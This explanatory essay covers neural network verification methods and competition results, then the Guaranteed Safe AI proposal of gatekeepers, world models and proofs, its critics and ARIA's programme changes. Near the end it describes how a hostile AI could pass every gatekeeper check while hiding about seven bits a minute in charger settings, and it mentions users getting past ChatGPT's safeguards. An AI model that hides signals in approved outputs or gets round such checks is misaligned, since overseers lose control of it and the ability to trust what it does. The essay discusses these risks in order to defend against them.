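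A programmer who writes a loop usually knows why it works and can turn that reason into an invariant, but nobody has such a reason for an individual weight in a neural network. A presentation at the Topos Institute (2025) calls verifying networks in a proof assistant infeasible because the networks are massive and have no parts that mean anything on their own.

Specifications are also a problem, because people train networks mainly for tasks they cannot define exactly. For example, nobody has a formula that is true of exactly the images that show a pedestrian. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls what researchers verify "properties" rather than "specifications".

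### Robustness

The most common property is *robustness*, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. An image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Suppose it classifies an image x₀ as a stop sign. It is robust at x₀ within distance ε if

for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i: score(stop sign, x) > score(c, x) for every other class c

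Here xᵢ is one brightness value of the image. On a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 1/255 typically lets each value move up or down by one of its 255 steps, a change people can hardly see. Even a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. Each can fall, rise or stay the same, so there are more than 10^1,465 images to cover. Testing a few million proves little, especially as attackers are good at finding the rare changes that fool a network.

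A robustness proof shows that a network gives the same answer for every image within a specified distance of one image. That answer may still be wrong, and the proof does not cover larger changes, such as snow on a road sign.

Some networks have properties closer to an ordinary specification. Researchers have trained networks to give the advice of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network receives five numbers describing the drone and another aircraft. Stanford HAI's *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* (2019) describes one requirement, that the network advise a strong right turn if the other aircraft approaches from the left.

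### Exact solving

Many networks use the function relu(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU unit is therefore either on or off, and once we know which units are on, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic. Verification is difficult because there are so many combinations of on and off units. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so it has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

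In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues extended an SMT solver to handle ReLUs without trying every combination. A network with two units shows how it works:

y = relu(x) + relu(−x), for x between −1 and 1

To prove that y never reaches 1.5, Reluplex looks for a counterexample. It gives each unit an input variable and an output variable, and at first ignores the connection between them. An algorithm for linear constraints might then propose x = 0 with both outputs at 0.75. Both outputs should be 0 when x = 0, so Reluplex sets the first to 0. For y to reach 1.5, the second must then be 1.5, which would require x = −1.5, outside the permitted range.

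If such repairs keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. In either case one output is 0 and the other is at most 1, so no counterexample exists. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver can often avoid splitting, which makes it efficient in practice.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, every exact method will take impractically long on some networks. The problem is hard because ReLUs can encode logic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 1 − relu(1 − a − b) is 1 when a or b is true, and 0 when both are false. One can combine such pieces into a network that can reach a certain output exactly when a given logical formula has a solution. A method that could verify every network quickly could therefore also solve every such formula quickly.

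### Bound propagation

A faster method calculates bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer, without determining which units are on. For the small network, relu(x) and relu(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This is true but imprecise, because y never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic does not account for both terms depending on the same x, just as the simple analyser in abstract interpretation did not account for a square never being negative.

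Straight-line bounds preserve more of this information. For x between −1 and 1, relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and relu(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1.

For the lower limit we can choose the slope, since relu(x) never falls below αx for any α between 0 and 1. With slope 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, we get only y ≥ x, and so y ≥ −1. With equal slopes, x cancels again and we get y ≥ 0. The method α-CROWN improves an initial choice of slopes by gradient ascent, much as training improves weights.

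Lines do not always give tight enough limits. The function relu(x) − relu(x − ½) never exceeds ½ on the same range, but the best available lines prove only that it never exceeds ¾. In a deep network, each layer's imprecision carries over to the next, and the final limits may be too wide to prove anything useful.

### Branch and bound

When the limits are too wide, the verifier can divide the problem and calculate new limits for each part. If we split the range of the first network at 0, even interval arithmetic gives the exact answer:

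| Range of x | relu(x) | relu(−x) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1, without splitting | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

*Branch and bound* repeats this, setting aside every part for which the limits prove the property and splitting the others again. The verifier stops when no parts remain or when it finds an input that violates the property. If a network has only a few inputs, the verifier can split their ranges. For images, it usually picks a unit that could be either on or off and treats the two cases separately.

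The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, includes these on-or-off assumptions directly in its calculation of the limits, which runs fast on graphics processors. The problem is still NP-complete, and the number of parts can still double with every split.

### What verifiers can handle

An annual competition measures progress. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits for each set of questions were meant to total at most six hours, but two sets exceeded this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports that the verifier α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 questions, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

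| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

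Verifying ACAS Xu now takes much less time than it first did. In the original experiments, Reluplex took an hour and a half to prove the rule about the strong right turn and 11 hours to find a counterexample to another rule. In 2026, several tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions, most within seconds, though on much faster hardware.

The overall figure of 94% makes the results look better than they are, because almost a third of the questions concern the tiny text filters. These filters are meant to recognise sentences of a certain kind, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only the small network that classifies the list. It checks a box of lists that includes those for a sentence and its paraphrases. In 662 of the 1,080 cases, the network misclassified some list in the box,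 though that list may not correspond to any real sentence.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGG16 questions and only 62% of the transformer questions. Some VGG16 questions allow only a single pixel to change, whereas the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer questions, left out images that a basic method could already verify. Transformers, the architecture used for language models, also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

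Language models are also much larger. Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG16. Researchers are still working on verifying parts of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verified how closely simpler, more readable networks match individual GPT-2 layers. They propose verifying a whole model one block at a time, by proving that every possible output of one block lies within the range of inputs assumed for the next. At the layer they examined most closely, the ranges they could handle were still about five times too small.

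*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers all of the small GPT-2, checking whether the model's predicted next word stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the input. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples for one size of change, but tests showed that some certificates were false. A factor of 2 eliminated the known false certificates but lowered the share certified to 40%. Because the factor was chosen by experiment, these certificates are weaker than a proof.

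Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them somewhat less accurate. One such network, which sorts small images into ten classes, classified 84% of unaltered test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% of the test images were both correctly classified and robust at ε = 2/255. For a version trained for ε = 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57% and 35%.

### Rounding errors and wrong verdicts

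Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. The 32-bit format that many networks use rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to its input and subtracts the same number in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, an input of 1 gives an output of 1. On the computer it gives 0, so a property correctly proved for the exact network can be false for the one people run.

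Practical networks rarely have such extreme weights, but small errors matter when two classes have almost equal scores. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited rounding errors to find images that a network misclassified, even though a verifier had certified the network as robust for the range of inputs that included them. The verifier can also round a limit in the wrong direction in its calculations.

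The competition's organisers used to accept counterexamples that missed the specification by a small margin, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because even the reference calculation rounds. PyRAT, which came third, is designed to account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

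Ordinary bugs in a verifier can also produce false proofs. In the competition, a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN solved. ACT may be better at these questions, but the organisers marked ten of its answers on other questions as incorrect. The transformer set excludes images for which an attack easily finds a counterexample, so it is poorly suited to exposing false proofs.

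One set of questions addresses this by hiding counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. α,β-CROWN gave its only incorrect answer in the main track on this set, which its own team had designed. Vibecheck, which came a close second overall, made no known errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, which wrote most of it.

The organisers do not yet require these tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check, just as Lean's kernel checks the proofs its tactics produce. They want to require this eventually.

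### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

The methods described so far treat a network simply as a large set of arithmetic operations. If researchers know how a network solves its task, they may be able to prove more with less calculation. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to learn from a network's weights how it solves its task.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 151 tiny transformers. Each reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. On average, the models are right 99.92% of the time.

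The models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so for the input 12, 40, 7, 33, the number 40 gets thousands of times as much attention as 33. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 39, the margin is much smaller, and a proof requires more care.

This explanation makes it possible to reason about many inputs together. One proof considers only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. From these it derives a limit that holds for all sequences. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation:

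| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| A shorter proof using the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less work than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third loses much more, because the explanation is not quite complete. The weights also contain small unexplained irregularities, and a proof must cover the worst possible combination of them. If 100 errors of 0.01 have random directions, they typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. Gross and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle, and it gets worse as networks get larger.

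With this method, a wrong explanation leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one, because the proof does not assume that the explanation is right. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses the length and strength of such proofs to judge explanations.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to networks trained on algebraic operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), this and similar work achieved meaningful guarantees on more interesting tasks, and more detailed explanations gave better guarantees. These models are still small, and each does one mathematical task. Finding an equally complete explanation of a language model would be far harder, and people would still have to define what the model should do.

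### Certificates for neural controllers

For networks that control machines, the property often concerns what happens over time. Suppose a drone must stay within 1 metre of its path. Its offset from the path is x metres, and every second its controller halves the offset. Simulating the flight can never cover an unlimited number of seconds, but a *certificate* can. This is a function V that assigns a number to every state, and here the two-unit network from earlier will do:

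V(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x)

A verifier has to prove two things:

- If V(x) ≤ 1, the drone is within 1 metre of its path.
- If V(x) ≤ 1, then V is still at most 1 a second later.

Both are true because V(x) is the distance from the path and halving x halves V. A drone that starts within 1 metre of the path therefore always stays within 1 metre of it. The condition V(x) ≤ 1 works like a loop invariant in a program.

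Researchers may not know a suitable formula for a real controller. They can instead train a second network to serve as the certificate, then have a verifier check the conditions for every state in a given range. If the check fails, the counterexample can guide further training. The training method does not have to be reliable, because a bad certificate fails the check. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) uses the same approach for chip designs and points out that checking a certificate is much simpler than solving the original problem.

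The checks are still demanding because they cover a range of states rather than the neighbourhood of one example, so the networks are small. One set of questions in the 2026 competition concerned control tasks with two to six state variables. The best tools answered all 12 questions, proving six certificates valid and refuting the other six. Another set concerned the stability of a small quadcopter, with 275 parameters in the combined network. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

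For the quadcopter, the researchers replaced the equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply to that network. The simple drone depends on its model in the same way. If gusts can push it off course at up to 0.4 metres a second, its offset after one second is at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 metres, and the certificate still works. A gust that pushes it at 0.6 metres a second could carry it to 1.1 metres, even though every step of the proof was correct.

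## The proposal to guarantee the safety of AI systems by proof

The drone's certificate holds only while the wind stays within the limits its model assumes. Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for far more capable AI systems, whose actions affect much more than how closely they follow a path. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the approach its name. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

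Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the limits of testing. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without human intervention probably fails less than once per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. Attackers also look for cases that testers missed. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. The researchers want developers of high-risk AI systems to show in advance, with numbers, that harm is sufficiently unlikely, as builders of aircraft and nuclear power plants must.

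### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts. A world model formally describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier tries to show that, within the world model, the system or one of its outputs meets the specification.

In use, the AI system proposes an output, such as a plan or a setting for a machine. The verifier uses the world model to work out the output's possible consequences and checks them against the specification. If the output passes, the verifier issues a certificate that other people can check, and a *gatekeeper* lets the output through. Otherwise the AI system tries again, or a simpler backup system takes over.

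The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm. For every world model M that the designers consider possible,

P_M(the system violates the specification) ≤ δ

Society should ideally choose the acceptable risk, δ. If δ is 0, the guarantee is an ordinary proof that the system never violates the specification in any of the models. Where nobody can prove a firm bound, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept some estimates that approach the right answer with more computing time, though such an estimate can still be wrong when the computation stops.

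A world model can give a range for a quantity instead of predicting its exact value, and the verifier must then check every value in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, by including everything a person might do instead of forecasting what they will do. They rank world models from black-box simulators trained on data, through models that experts have fully audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. One system can combine several kinds, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

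### A worked case: charging cars without overloading the grid

Electricity grids are one of the more promising uses for such proofs. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes SAGEflex, a project on learned controllers for electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. Grid operators have not adopted such controllers because they come without safety guarantees.

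Here is a much simplified example. A transformer supplies a neighbourhood and can carry 500 kilowatts (kW). Every minute, a neural network proposes how much power, c, the neighbourhood's car chargers may draw. A meter gives m, the current use of everything else in the homes. The specification is that the total load never exceeds 500 kW. The gatekeeper applies one rule:

```
if m + 25 + c ≤ 500
    then set the chargers to c for one minute
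    else switch the chargers off for one minute
```

The world model has four assumptions. The meter is accurate to within 5 kW, the homes' other use rises by at most 20 kW within a minute, that use never exceeds 450 kW, and the chargers never draw more than their setting.

The proof has two cases. If the gatekeeper accepts c, the homes use at most m + 5 + 20 during that minute, so the total is at most m + 25 + c, which is at most 500. If it switches the chargers off, the total is at most 450. With m = 320, the gatekeeper accepts a proposal of 155 kW but rejects one of 180 kW, because the load could then reach 525 kW.

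| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| In the model, the rule keeps the load at or below 500 kW | Proved above |
| The gatekeeper's code follows the rule | Provable with a program verifier |
| The meter is accurate to within 5 kW | Assumed, from tests of the meter |
| The homes' use stays below 450 kW and rises by at most 20 kW a minute | Assumed, from past records |
| The chargers obey | Assumed; a hacked charger might not |
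| A load of up to 500 kW is safe | Assumed, from the transformer's rating |

No row concerns the neural network. The guarantee would hold even if the network were badly trained or hostile, so nobody has to verify its weights. But the guarantee doesn't cover whether the network does its job. For example, a network that always proposes 0 meets the specification even though no car ever charges.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the assumed rows. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the assumptions fail in at most one minute in a million, or about once in two years, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. The true probability may be much higher, since a failed assumption need not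 cause an overload. However, nobody can prove that the chosen value of ε is correct. Past records may suggest that the homes' power use hardly ever rises by more than 20 kW in a minute, but after a power cut every heater in the street may come on at once.

### The claim that only proof will do

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because even the most intelligent system cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

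Part of their argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and would use it if it were malicious.

For a finite system with a complete formal description, the first step is correct, because one could in principle check every state. But a violation may exist and still be practically impossible to reach. For example, the claim that nobody can read an encrypted message without being given the key is false, because an attacker might guess the key. But a guess at a 128-bit key succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁸, and people reasonably rely on that. The theorem also applies only to the formal description, so an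 attack such as Rowhammer can break a system whose description treats memory as perfect.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to close such gaps by extending proof to the hardware. Chips would run only programs that carry a proof of safety. Machines such as drones and DNA synthesisers would have secure hardware that checks each action against formal rules before the machine carries it out. Terrorists who tried to make a virus with an AI system's help would need the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones, and could not use any of them without a proof of safety.

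The programs that run on these chips would generally not be neural networks, but the authors expect little loss of performance. Networks learn well because a small change in a weight has a gradual effect, so training can improve them step by step, whereas a search through all possible programs has no such guidance. Once training has found a good algorithm, this advantage no longer matters, and ordinary code could run the same algorithm. Tegmark's later proposal to have networks write out what they have learned as verified software goes back to this paper.

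Tegmark and Omohundro see two ways to extract the algorithm from the network. The network could output an explanation of it, as a physicist writes down the law by which objects fall, or a second AI system could work it out from the network's weights. They worry that the first method may require AGI, by which time it could be too late. The second depends on mechanistic interpretability, which could not fully explain even the tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers.

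Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubts that explicit software will ever match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. People would therefore keep using neural networks for those tasks, and the risks would still have to be managed. Limiting AI to building tools would not last either, because a user can turn a tool into an agent simply by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying that action out. Chips that block unproved code could prevent this, but only if nearly all powerful chips worked that way.

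### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification but objects to what some of its supporters promise, partly because even small language models are far too large for verification tools. The gatekeeper avoids this difficulty by checking outputs. Hatfield-Dodds anticipates this answer and says it has "just moved it around a bit", because the developer now has to convince everyone that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly which dangers there are and why they would or would not occur.

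Andrew Dickson, another critic, makes a similar point with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a transistor would not fail. Dickson expects any proof about AI in the physical world to apply only to a rough approximation of that world.

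*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model of the world, but argues that a model can be true without being exact. For example, if the model includes only an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature, and the real temperature always stays below it, a proof can rely on that bound without using the exact temperature. The essay adds that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets people inspect them.

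The charging example supports this reply. The operator started with a network that nobody understands and ended with a short list of claims about meters and household electricity, which engineers know how to test. Moving the problem helps if the new problem is easier. That depends on the subject, and the critics' best examples come from biology and society.

### Bodies, minds and missing measurements

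Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers to require a proof that a sequence is safe. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating the whole body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Society may be even harder to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone, the developer would have to know who will read it and what they already believe.

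*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies by proposing to prove something narrower. A virus has to enter a person's cells to infect them, so the proof would compare every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and would model only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If no pair can let the virus in, it cannot infect a person. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells, but a conservative model is allowed to make that kind of mistake.

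The reply is weaker on the opposite mistake, in which the model of how proteins interact misses a pair that lets a virus in. The scheme assumes the model never does this, and no proof assistant can check that assumption about chemistry. A sequence can also do harm without infecting anyone, for example by encoding a toxin. The essay concedes that the full scheme is too hard for current technology.

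Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest synthesisers that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. This proposal is far more realistic, because a program can compare an order with a list, and a verifier can prove that the program rejects every match. The proof would not show that the list is complete, or stop someone from ordering harmless-looking fragments from several suppliers and joining them.

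Dickson's next objection is that even a perfect model needs data on the initial state of the world. Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). The reply is that only exact predictions need complete data. The gatekeeper for the chargers needs one measurement, accurate to within 5 kW, and doesn't need data on which appliances each household is using.

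However, the ranges get wider the further ahead one looks. If the gatekeeper had to approve a setting for a whole hour, the assumed limit of 20 kW a minute would be useless, since it allows a rise of 1,200 kW. Only the 450 kW ceiling would still help, leaving just 50 kW for the cars. In a chaotic system, the ranges can soon become too wide to prove anything. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore recommends the method for well-understood systems without much chaos, such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots.

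Omohundro has added that engineers choose what they build, so they can design systems whose safety is provable instead of trying to verify existing ones. This approach works for gatekeepers, chargers and chips, but it does not help with human bodies or public opinion, which nobody designed.

### Short guarantees, backups and monitors

Dickson expects any guarantees about the physical world to cover only short periods. Supporters reply that short guarantees can be enough if there is a safe backup. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still take over after the next step or two, and it repeats the check as the system runs. The charging rule works this way, since switching the chargers off is always safe.

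A *runtime monitor* adds protection against a wrong model by comparing what happens with what the model allows. Suppose the meter shows 320 kW, actual use is 325 kW, and the gatekeeper has allowed 155 kW for the cars. If the homes' use then jumps by 30 kW, the load reaches 510 kW. The monitor detects that the rise exceeded 20 kW and turns the chargers off. A transformer will normally survive a brief overload of 2%, but the load has already violated the specification. Monitors and backups suit dangers that build up slowly and that someone can reverse, so they don't suit the release of a virus.

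A hostile AI system might also cause harm through outputs that pass every check. With m = 320, it can choose any whole number of kilowatts from 0 to 155, and these 156 options let it send about seven bits of hidden information a minute to anyone watching the load. The suggested defence is to require a proof that the proposed answer is the only correct one, so that the system can only give that answer or decline. For the chargers, always requiring the highest safe setting would prevent this hidden signalling but would also leave no choice of setting to the network.

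Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a proof applies to the machine in front of them, since that machine could have a hidden backdoor that the verified one lacks. The reply proposes cryptographic identification and hardware that reveals tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that devices erase their secret keys when tampered with, but they list provable tamper detection as an unsolved problem.

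Part of the dispute is about what supporters promise. Dickson would find rough estimates of failure rates much more reasonable than proofs that AI systems will never cause harm. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this a false choice, because one can prove that a risk is at most 1%. This answers the objection to the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, though such a bound still depends on the model. It is a weaker defense of Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of AI systems that provably never lie, escape or invent bioweapons.

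Finally, Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs, but not soon enough with models and specifications. The prediction about proofs has come true, as AI systems now write proofs millions of lines long. In the work on Signal, specifications took most of the researchers' effort, which suggests that the doubt about models and specifications was reasonable too. Supporters expect AI assistants to draft world models for experts to audit, but an expert can miss a false assumption in a model as easily as in a specification.

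### How ARIA's programme changed

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), first directed by Dalrymple, was to be the largest test of these ideas. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, the original aims in early 2024 were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

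The plan had three tracks, for tools, machine learning and applications. For the machine learning track, ARIA invited bids by 1 October 2025 for a single £18 million grant to develop AI that could use the programme's tools. In November it dropped the track. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no bid would succeed. ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged.

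ARIA then changed the applications track, cancelling a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turning to cybersecurity, although existing first-round projects could finish. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, cites faster progress and also says that events had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". Open availability matters because people who can download a powerful model can run it without a gatekeeper.

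Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the May thesis that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become "less likely", so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The £18 million goes to the tools. Energy, transport and medical devices remain later goals, and the thesis still discusses proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable.

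ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals from 20 May, puts cybersecurity first because an attacker who can only send bits through wires has a limited set of options, which engineers can in principle describe completely. The call excludes attacks that trick people, exploit wrongly configured systems or tamper with suppliers, and cites estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Even within these limits, ARIA warns that the specification and the list of possible attacks may be incomplete, and that trusted components may fail. Teams therefore build and verify software for six weeks, a separate team attacks it for a week, and the builders spend another week reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

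By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. The next round offered £2.5–3.5 million per team. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, applications closed on 31 October and applicants were due to hear by 30 November. On 3 December, the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* showed that ARIA was still accepting proposals from teams that build verified software. The page had no dates yet for the following round and listed the machine-learning call as cancelled. The whole programme is due to end in late 2027.

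None of this shows that a gatekeeper would fail if someone built one. ARIA dropped the machine-learning track because it expected other developers to produce the same abilities, which counts slightly in favour of the technical plan. The change is much worse for the hope that everyone would adopt gatekeepers, and Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal needs even wider agreement because it depends on what the world's chips will run. The argument with Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds is largely unchanged, because the cancelled round would have tested whether world models of physical systems are good enough to rely on. Verifying network software does not test this, however secure the software is.
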